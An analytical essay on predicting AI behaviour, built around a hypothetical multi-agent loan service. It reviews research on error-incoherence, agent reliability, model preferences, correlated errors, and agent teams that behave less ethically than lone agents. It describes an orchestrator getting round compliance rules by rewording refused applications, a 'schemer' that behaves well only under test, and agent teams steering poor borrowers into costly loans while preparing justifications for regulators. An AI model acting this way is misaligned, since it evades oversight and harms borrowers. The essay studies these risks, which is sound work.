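Suppose the orchestrator in the loan service consistently tries to get many loans approved. A manager who knows this can predict that a new compliance rule will cut approvals by less than the lender hopes, because the orchestrator will find a way round it. She can't say whether it will reword applications, split one large loan into two small ones, or do something else. But she can predict the smaller cut without having seen a similar rule before. She could not have learned this from last year's files, because the rule did not exist then.

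The method doesn't help predict outcomes that the goal doesn't determine, so the novice cannot say how many pawns Kasparov will have at the end. The harm an AI system does may well be a side effect of this kind. The method also requires a competent system, because a beginner who wants to win may still lose. Finally, it requires knowing the right goal. If the manager thinks the orchestrator aims for sound loans when it actually aims for approvals, her predictions about every new rule will be wrong in the same direction.

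### Bias, variance and their ratio

If no short goal fits a system's behaviour, the observer has to run it many times and keep count. Statisticians split the error they find this way into two parts. Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers spread around that average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

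error = bias² + variance

and error-incoherence, the measure that Hägele and colleagues introduced in *The Hot Mess of AI*, is

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Two systems answer a yes-or-no question whose right answer is 1. The first always answers 0. The second answers 0 in one run out of ten and 1 in the other nine, so its average answer is 0.9 and its squared bias is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Nine tenths of its answers are 0.1 from that average and one tenth are 0.9 away, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

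| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers 1 in 90% of runs | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Answers 1 in 99% of runs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The second system is far better than the first and far more "incoherent", and the third is better and more "incoherent" still. On a single yes-or-no question, a system that errs with probability p has an error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p, which is also its rate of correct answers.

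Error-incoherence becomes more informative over many questions, where it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Suppose two credit-scoring agents each get a tenth of their decisions wrong on the same hundred files. One gets the same ten files wrong every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a one-in-ten chance of getting each file wrong on any run, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The lender can identify the first agent's mistakes after a single run and send those ten files to a person. Knowing which files the second agent got wrong in one run doesn't help predict which it will get wrong in the next.

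### What the Hot Mess experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). In SWE-bench, a coding test, agents fixed bugs in real software, and the score depended on how many automated checks their code passed. The models also answered safety questions about topics such as self-preservation and their willingness to accept changes to their training objectives.

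The thirty answers to each science and general knowledge question came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three answers per set. The commercial models could also give a probability for every option, so that their answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a single guess. The main results use a version of the bias-variance split designed for probabilities, but the squared-error version showed similar patterns.

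Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors varied more from run to run on questions the models reasoned about for longer. The same was true of coding agents that took more actions. In their summary of the work, they call this their most robust finding.

Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), larger models made fewer mistakes on all groups of MMLU questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

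The team also built an artificial case in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow bowl, then trained small language-model-style networks of several sizes to imitate its steps. In the test, each network made the whole descent alone, starting each step from where its last one ended. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

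The commercial models in these experiments were at the frontier in summer 2025 and are now well behind it. No one seems to have published a direct replication on newer models.

### Disputes about what the results mean

Models reason longer on harder questions, so the apparent effect of length may be an effect of difficulty. To account for this, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer-than-median attempts at each question with the shorter ones. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence.

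That comparison holds the question fixed, but it leaves another explanation open. As one critic noted, a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the available answers, while a long argument can make several look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built, whichever model was answering. The cause hardly matters for day-to-day prediction, since a lender who notices that refusals with long transcripts are less repeatable can act on that without knowing why. But it matters to anyone who infers that future models will fail more erratically because they will reason for longer.

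A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks bring more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can also be consistent. A student who has learned the wrong formula will give the same wrong answer thirty times, and the hard questions could have produced many errors of this kind.

The claims about size held up less well. The same critique accuses the paper of selective emphasis and cites its results for Gemma 3, a family of four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. One of the researchers agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligence, and said they would revise it. Besides renaming the measure, they changed their online summary, which now describes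 "an inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence. The summary still suggests that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for.

One commenter defended that suggestion more carefully than the paper does. The commenter argued that if a model became very good at achieving goals before training had fixed which goal it should have, it would pursue its mistaken goal competently and consistently, so its failures would be mostly bias. Finding mostly variance would therefore count against this picture. The commenter thought this evidence was "extremely weak", which seems right. A steady misconception produces bias even without a mistaken goal, and clumsy pursuit of a mistaken goal produces variance. As the critique points out, the small networks in the artificial descent had high bias because they lacked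 ability, and nobody would call them misaligned.

Another criticism is that variance lumps together failures with different causes. Suppose the loan service's compliance agent approves a loan to a 17-year-old. It may have read her age on page one and lost track of it after forty pages of bank statements. It may never have looked up her age, although a single query would have returned it. Or it may have kept track of her age but given it too little weight. The critic who drew these distinctions proposed separating the cases by repeating the crucial fact just before the decision, then offering the agent a way to ask for more information, and seeing which failures remain. He expected lost information to account for most of the variance on long tasks. Nobody appears to have run the test, but if he is right, the lender could predict many of the failures from the length of the file.

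### Averaging over repeated answers

Variance is much easier to reduce than bias. If a system gives E independent answers to one question, averaging them divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, combined them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance fell as 1/E, as expected.

For the system that answers 1 in 90% of runs, averaging nine answers cuts the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error from 0.1 to 0.02. The lender does even better by taking the majority answer of the nine, which is wrong less than once in a thousand questions. Neither method improves the results of the system that always answers 0.

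Voting can also make a system less accurate. If a system finds the right answer in only 40 per cent of runs, the majority of nine runs is right about 27 per cent of the time. The output becomes slightly steadier, with variance falling from 0.24 to about 0.20, but the squared bias rises from 0.36 to about 0.54. An operator who checks only whether reruns agree will think the system has improved.

Repetition also requires that the operator can discard answers. The lender can score an application nine times before it decides, but it can't send a borrower nine different offers and then average them. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about agents that act in the world, whose actions are often irreversible. They add that errors tend to accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them.

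### Later measurements of reliability

The closest later evidence is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files (the GAIA benchmark) and on 26 simulated airline-booking customer-service cases (from τ-bench). Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so the remaining variation had other causes, such as how the servers scheduled their calculations.

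Over these two years of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

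The Hot Mess paper uses a different measure, so this result does not necessarily support it. Rabanser and colleagues measure how much all outcomes vary, while Hägele and colleagues measure the share of error that is due to variation. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)², so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that improves from 90 to 99 per cent success on every task goes from 0.64 to 0.96 and counts as much more consistent. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so by that measure it has become less coherent. Rabanser and colleagues' measure is the better one for a lender who wants to know whether tomorrow's decision will match today's.

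Rabanser and colleagues also found no uniform effect of difficulty. On the research tasks, some models became steadily less consistent as the level rose, while others became more consistent. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and only five runs per task. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will pass all five runs 59 per cent of the time and look perfectly reliable.

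More encouragingly, recent models are better at stating how likely they are to have succeeded. When they report 80 per cent confidence, they are right closer to 80 per cent of the time. An operator can handle variance by passing the doubtful cases to a person, but only if the models report lower confidence when they have actually failed. On the research tasks, their ability to do this had not noticeably improved.

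### Whether models have goals to predict from

If AI systems acquire stable preferences as they grow, they should become easier to predict from their goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that AI systems are already acquiring such preferences. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to reply with only "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking "A" would not be mistaken for a preference.

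They then fitted a utility function to the choices, allowing for some noise. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average values of 2 and 1, and their squared spreads add up to 1, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time. The closer such a function comes to the actual choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

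Larger models were more decisive and contradicted themselves less. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle of the kind that a money pump exploits, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. This is compatible with the Hot Mess results, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still vary its answers to the same hard chemistry question.

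It is much less clear how far the fitted preferences hold beyond the questions used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of choices to calculate exchange rates between lives, meaning how many people of one nationality a model treats as worth one person of another. A critic reran the comparison on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with wording that made clear the people would otherwise die, and the preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. One of the researchers replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world. He also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) raises a similar worry about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may reflect the survey's design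 more than the model.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked for the most that this person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a model's estimates are $200 for one room and $150 for another, and both have the same listed price, its answer to the second question should be a $50 increase for the better room. The two kinds of answer disagreed by large amounts, even after averaging over repeated questions, and no single utility function fitted them. This doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, but it shows that a model's answers can be consistent within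 one form of question and still contradict its answers to another.

The most important test for prediction is whether the preferences a model expresses in a questionnaire affect what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first reproduced the earlier result. Utility functions fitted to the choices of seven models predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94 per cent accuracy on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations as entries in a competition. They told the models that if the entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

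Promising a model an outcome it preferred did not detectably improve its writing. Judges who could not see the promised outcome chose the entry written for the preferred one 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6). The quality of the writing could change, because entries written after a plea for strong effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The fitted function therefore predicted a model's answers to more questions of the same sort, but not how well it would write.

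But values do seem to affect behaviour in some settings, and an observer has to check each one. When the prize would go to a cause that almost anyone would call harmful, the models in the same study did worse work than with no prize, winning only about 40 per cent of comparisons. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in an agentic task that earns a donation depends on who receives it.

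One way to do that is to infer preferences from choices with consequences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates what a model values from its decisions under uncertainty, and finds that these estimates describe its actions substantially better than its own statements do. This method again relies on past runs, but finding a goal in them is still very useful because a goal can help predict behavior in cases that no run has covered. On present evidence, though, the goals that researchers can recover from language models generalize only slightly beyond the observed cases.

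### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose the lender tests its service on 3,000 applications and finds no serious failure. If the service fails with probability p on each application, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 1,000, so the lender can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. In general, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs without a serious failure, which statisticians call the rule of three.

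At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the lender could still face five failures a month among its 5,000 applications. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Five unlawful refusals would do far more harm than five clumsy letters. To lower the bound to one in a million, the lender would need three million runs without a failure, which is fifty years of applications.

Other industries aim for far lower error rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To confirm that rate by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly without such an error for more than 340,000 years. Aviation engineers therefore also rely on knowing how the parts work and how they fail. Developers of language models know much less about how their systems work and fail, so they depend more on test records.

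The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models remain sensitive to rewording that keeps the same meaning. If brokers start filling in applications in a new style, or the supplier of the credit-scoring model replaces it with a newer version, the lender's 3,000 clean runs may be of little use in predicting how the system will handle new files. A bound on the average rate does not protect against an applicant who discovers which wording triggers the failure and uses it every time.

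The calculation fails for a system that behaves differently when people test it. Writers on AI risk call such a system a schemer if it pursues a goal its developers would reject and behaves well for as long as it judges that they are watching. Testing does little to rule out a schemer. Suppose that before any tests an evaluator gives a 50 per cent chance that the system never fails, a 49 per cent chance that it has an ordinary fault and fails once in a thousand runs, and a 1 per cent chance that it is a schemer that recognises every test. A system with the ordinary fault has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 test runs without failing, while the safe system and the schemer are both certain to do so. After a clean record, the probability of the ordinary fault therefore falls from 49 to about 5 per cent, but the probability of a schemer rises from 1 to nearly 2 per cent.

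Here an erratic system is easier to oversee than a schemer. If its failures don't depend on whether it is being tested, they will appear in tests at the same rate as on similar real files, and enough runs will reveal all but the rare ones. A schemer has to recognise every test and hold back each time, which requires the run-to-run consistency that an erratic system lacks. If it slipped once in a thousand tests, 3,000 runs would probably expose it. But measuring error-incoherence would not identify a schemer that holds back in tests, because it would show only its ordinary mistakes there. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* says such systems would "look “incoherent” but friendly while you're measuring them".

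Someone who knew the schemer's goal could predict both its good behaviour in tests and the change once the tests stopped, even with no failures on record, while someone who had only the test results would expect the good behaviour to continue.

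## Predicting a composite from its components

A lender that buys its four agents from four suppliers will probably receive a test report from each. Each supplier has run its own agent many more times than the lender could, but nobody has run the four together. Whether the lender can use the reports to predict how the loan service will behave depends on how the agents' errors are related and on whether the agents behave in the service as they did in the tests.

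### Chains, reviewers and pairs

Suppose an application goes through ten steps, each right 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step makes the decision wrong. If the errors are independent, the service gets 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent, of its decisions right. With 5,000 applications a month, it gets about 478 wrong, compared with 50 if there were only one step.

A fault gets past a group of reviewers only if every one of them misses it. Three reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults will jointly miss 0.1 per cent if their errors are independent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same faults, they will jointly miss 10 per cent, the same as one reviewer working alone.

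| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each right 99% of the time | 90.4% of decisions right | 99% of decisions right |
| Three reviewers, each missing 10% of faults | 0.1% of faults get through | 10% of faults get through |

The chain is fairly easy to predict. The service will be right between 90 and 99 per cent of the time however the steps' errors are related, with the lower figure applying if no two steps ever fail on the same file. The reviewers are harder to predict, because together they miss 0.1 per cent of faults if their errors are independent and 10 per cent if they all miss the same ones. Even a modest overlap raises the rate sharply. Suppose that none of the three can detect 5 per cent of the faults, and that each independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, but together they miss 5 per cent, fifty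 times the estimate for independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would hardly lower this figure.

Both calculations rely on the suppliers' percentages, which may not hold when the agents work together. The compliance agent may be right 99 per cent of the time on the tidy files its supplier used, but less often on the credit-scoring agent's output. A later step may also correct an earlier mistake, so the lender can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low. Reid and colleagues list many other failures that arise only when agents interact.

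The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Four agents form six pairs, but 16 agents form 120, and if some faults need three agents to produce them, there are also 560 groups of three to test. Routing every message through one of the 16 agents, an orchestrator, reduces the 120 links to 15. However, that count includes only the links the designer intended, and agents can interact through others, as they did in the OpenAI incident, where the design included no links between agents.

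### Different models, similar mistakes

A lender that wants independent reviewers might buy them from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked how much this helps. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

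Models from the same company tended to err more alike, as one would expect. But so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will, if independent, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91 per cent, they have covered half the distance from 82 to 100, and their similarity is

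κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

They are then both wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent for independent models. Goel and colleagues refine this formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models' mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unclear.

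Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong. Good models would all give the same answer to such questions, which could explain part of the trend with accuracy. Faulty keys can hardly explain all of the agreement, because on the larger leaderboard every pair of models, including weak ones, agreed more often than chance predicts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from their majority. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

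n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they were unanimous they were right 91 per cent of the time, which is respectable but far below the 99.99 per cent that nine independent judges would reach. The panel barely beat its best member on this task and lost to it on two others. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the panel might do better on clearer questions. People's errors overlap too, though less: the comparable figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8.

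Other recent measurements also show that models tend to make the same errors. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison is rougher, because the human range comes from other research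 and a surprising event will push all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

Buying from four suppliers therefore brings less independence than it seems to, though it may still make collusion harder. A checking agent may also be most lenient with agents that make the same mistakes it does, which is where the lender most needs it to be strict. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Voting among agents, like voting among repeated answers from one model, helps correct mistakes that vary but not mistakes that most voters share, so a panel of erratic reviewers can outperform a panel of more consistent reviewers who share a misconception.

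Shared judgments also matter where nobody set out to build a composite. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that fifth may have been poor candidates, whom good rankings should all place low. But a borrower whom one model underrates would gain less than she expects from applying to a second lender.

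### Complex interactions and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small faults combine. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Closed valves kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Inspectors could have examined each of these parts without foreseeing the accident.

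Perrow identified complex interactions and tight coupling as two properties that make such accidents likely. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when each process follows quickly on the last, with no slack to pause or try another way. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, because a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough to follow. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling, and Perrow concluded that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

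If the loan service's orchestrator queues its decisions for staff to release the next morning, someone may notice that 300 approvals have gone to one address. But if it pays out within seconds, the money will be gone before anyone looks.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) retells a parable by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. If a watchmaker is interrupted, the unfinished assembly falls apart. One builds each watch in a single sequence, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. If each part brings a 1 per cent chance of interruption, the first finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). The second completes a subassembly 90.4 per cent of the time, never loses more than a few minutes' work, and is about four thousand times faster overall. Simon called systems like the second watch "nearly decomposable"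 because their parts interact far more within each group than between groups, so in the short run each group behaves almost as it would alone. In such a system, results from testing the parts should carry over to the whole quite well.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied to Perrow's pessimism with studies of organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than his theory implies. On American aircraft carriers, they found that crews rehearsed constantly and listened in on one another's work. Perrow had argued that complex systems need local discretion and tightly coupled systems need central control, and that no organisation can provide both. The carrier crews appeared to switch between the two, deferring to rank in quiet periods and to whoever knew most in busy ones, and even a very junior sailor could stop a landing.

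The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough near-accidents to side mostly with Perrow. The Berkeley group also picked organisations with good records, so their work can't show how many others did the same things and failed. Still, their work gives a reason not to treat accidents as inevitable, and it suggests checking whether an agent in a system of AI agents can stop the work when it sees a problem.

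### Agents that behaved better alone

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a team of AI agents behaves well when its individual agents do. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and one, Sohl-Dickstein, proposed the hot mess theory. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model.

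Ten of the twelve tasks were consultancy jobs, each modelled on conduct that an American federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent, and its data show that poorer and minority borrowers who keep refinancing bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent. The agents in a team played managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and imagined the discussion. Each job had 15 runs.

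The other two tasks were software projects, each run 50 times. In each run, a manager agent divided the work among coding agents that approved one another's code. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would draw the most views, from a collection in which false stories drew more views than true ones. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

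Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it and counting false articles and missed cases of sepsis. For the consultancy proposals, seven AI models from different companies gave marks from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, meaning adherence to principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains its models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics, with an ethics gap of 2.92 points in the consultancy tasks. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned nearly perfect ethics marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that completed the task.

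A panel of AI graders is open to Kohli's objection, so the human check is important. Crowdworkers rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out, ignoring any cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38, a smaller gap than the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how much the raters would have agreed with each other.

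#### How the constraint got lost

Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow ones, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, did their tasks without mentioning any. A manager that divides a job has to write down what each part requires, and whatever it leaves out tends to get lost. When agents did object by email, the others ignored them and left them out of later messages. The work continued without them, whereas on an aircraft carrier a sailor who sees a problem can halt the landing.

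This makes refusal a weak safeguard in a team. Suppose an agent refuses a certain job 60 per cent of the time. If five such agents decide independently and any one of them can do the job, all five refuse only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6^5). Here the lender would prefer agents that make the same errors, or at least refuse the same jobs.

In the bank example, a single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and offered a responsible lending plan that scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its agents had raised concerns, which the team dealt with by adding a file of justifications to show the regulator.

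One of the software runs looks more like a mistake. The team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as an aim, but its code ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False stories made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. That ranking would have made sense as a queue for fact-checkers, so perhaps one agent misunderstood what it was for. In another run, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

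#### Other structures and other models

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancy teams with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and contact lists. These features made little difference, but the agents' instructions mattered more. Teams with a larger share of agents told to ignore ethics scored worse on ethics and better on business.

Changing the model made a large difference. The table shows how far teams fell short of single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

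| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in two settings, and the teams' advantage in business value nearly disappeared. In the third, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. The GPT models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. The effect of assembling agents depended on the model and the task in ways that tests of single agents did not reveal, and that result is likely to last even though all of these models are now well behind the frontier.

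The agents in a team had the same client and the same task, and the Opus 4.1 teams pursued the client's goal more single-mindedly than the lone agents did, so these results are not evidence about scattered goals. A lone agent weighed the bank's profit against the harm to borrowers, while the team gave much less weight to that harm. By the definition used here, the team was if anything closer to a unified agent than its members were. A bank that had tested only the lone agent would have wrongly expected the team to be cautious, because of the composite's structure rather than any incoherence.

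### Separated roles and restricted information

Waites thinks structure can also make a composite more reliable than its components. Banks and scientific journals separate duties and restrict what each person can see, rather than assuming everyone is trustworthy. Waites built a document-writing system on the same plan. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, so it can't excuse a gap in the argument by pointing to evidence in them. It has no function for opening the sources, so no prompt can make it consult them. A draft that fails either check goes back to the Composer.

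Unlike the objectors in Shen and colleagues' consultancy teams, who could only send emails, the Corroborator can keep a draft from reaching the Critic by rejecting it.

Waites reports that 69 per cent of 474 projects finished successfully. The Corroborator examined 733 documents and labelled 52 per cent of them as containing fabrication. Nobody independently checked which documents did contain fabrication, so this figure is not a detection rate. Waites takes the near-even split as a sign that the Corroborator could tell good drafts from bad, but random rejection by coin toss would also reject about half. In the 98 projects with a full set of marks, the Critic's mark rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. Some of that rise comes from the stopping rule, since the system kept revising until the mark reached 85.

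One user asked for a summary of a literature review, which was impossible because the source was only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. After a second rejection, the Composer produced a plain bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28. In the fourth draft, the Composer declined to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85. The checks pushed this system towards a refusal, whereas refusals tended to disappear in Shen and colleagues' teams.

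But the system had access to theories about institutions and honest refusal while it worked, because it was also drafting the paper about itself. Waites acknowledges this, and also that the study used only one model family and did not compare the system with a single agent. The design does not remove blind spots that come from that family, although giving the two checkers different information may make their errors less alike. Repeated attempts also weaken the check. If the Corroborator overlooks a certain fabrication one time in ten, and the Composer only rewords it each time, the chance that it gets through within five attempts is 41 per cent. The loan service's orchestrator did much the same when it reworded refused applications until one passed. *Artificial Organisations* therefore describes well how to build a check that agents cannot bypass, but it provides little evidence that the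 results are reliable.

### When tests of the parts are enough

The lender can use the four test reports to rule agents out, because an agent that fails on its own will probably fail in the service too. The reports can justify confidence in the whole service only if further conditions hold.

The lender has to know how its reviewers' errors overlap. It can find out with little effort by running all the reviewers on the same few hundred files and measuring the share of faults that they all miss. If that share is 5 per cent, the lender should plan for 5 per cent of faults to go undetected, regardless of the figures in the separate reports.

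The agents have to be coupled loosely enough that each one encounters roughly the same conditions in service as in testing. It helps to fix the format of what agents pass to each other, store results where a later failure cannot corrupt them, and delay any irreversible action. All of these measures slow the system down, and speed is often why the lender wanted agents.

The configuration also has to stay the same. If each of the four agents has had three versions, there are 81 possible configurations, and one configuration's record is weak evidence about the others. The results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 show how much can change when only the model changes. A lender can freeze the versions of its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses this unilateral control once its agents deal with agents that others run. For example, a borrower's agent can change without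 anyone telling the lender.

Even then, only a test of the assembled service will reveal a constraint lost between agents. The lender could submit 300 applications that break a rule that only one agent has been given, and check whether that agent's objection reaches the final decision. If the service approves none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the share of such applications it would approve.

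## Finding out what a system is pursuing

Suppose the loan service passes its tests, and a regulator then receives complaints that the service steers people on low incomes into bad loans. The lender sells two loans, one much cheaper than the other over its full term. Every applicant qualifies for the cheaper one, but 70 per cent of low-income applicants get the more expensive loan, compared with 19 per cent of high-income applicants. The regulator wants to know whether the service is pursuing this result.

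Some people who worry about incoherent composites would expect her to fail. A good enough inspection could discover a unified agent's single objective, but an incoherent composite has no such objective, so she could inspect all four models and still not learn what the whole service is pursuing.

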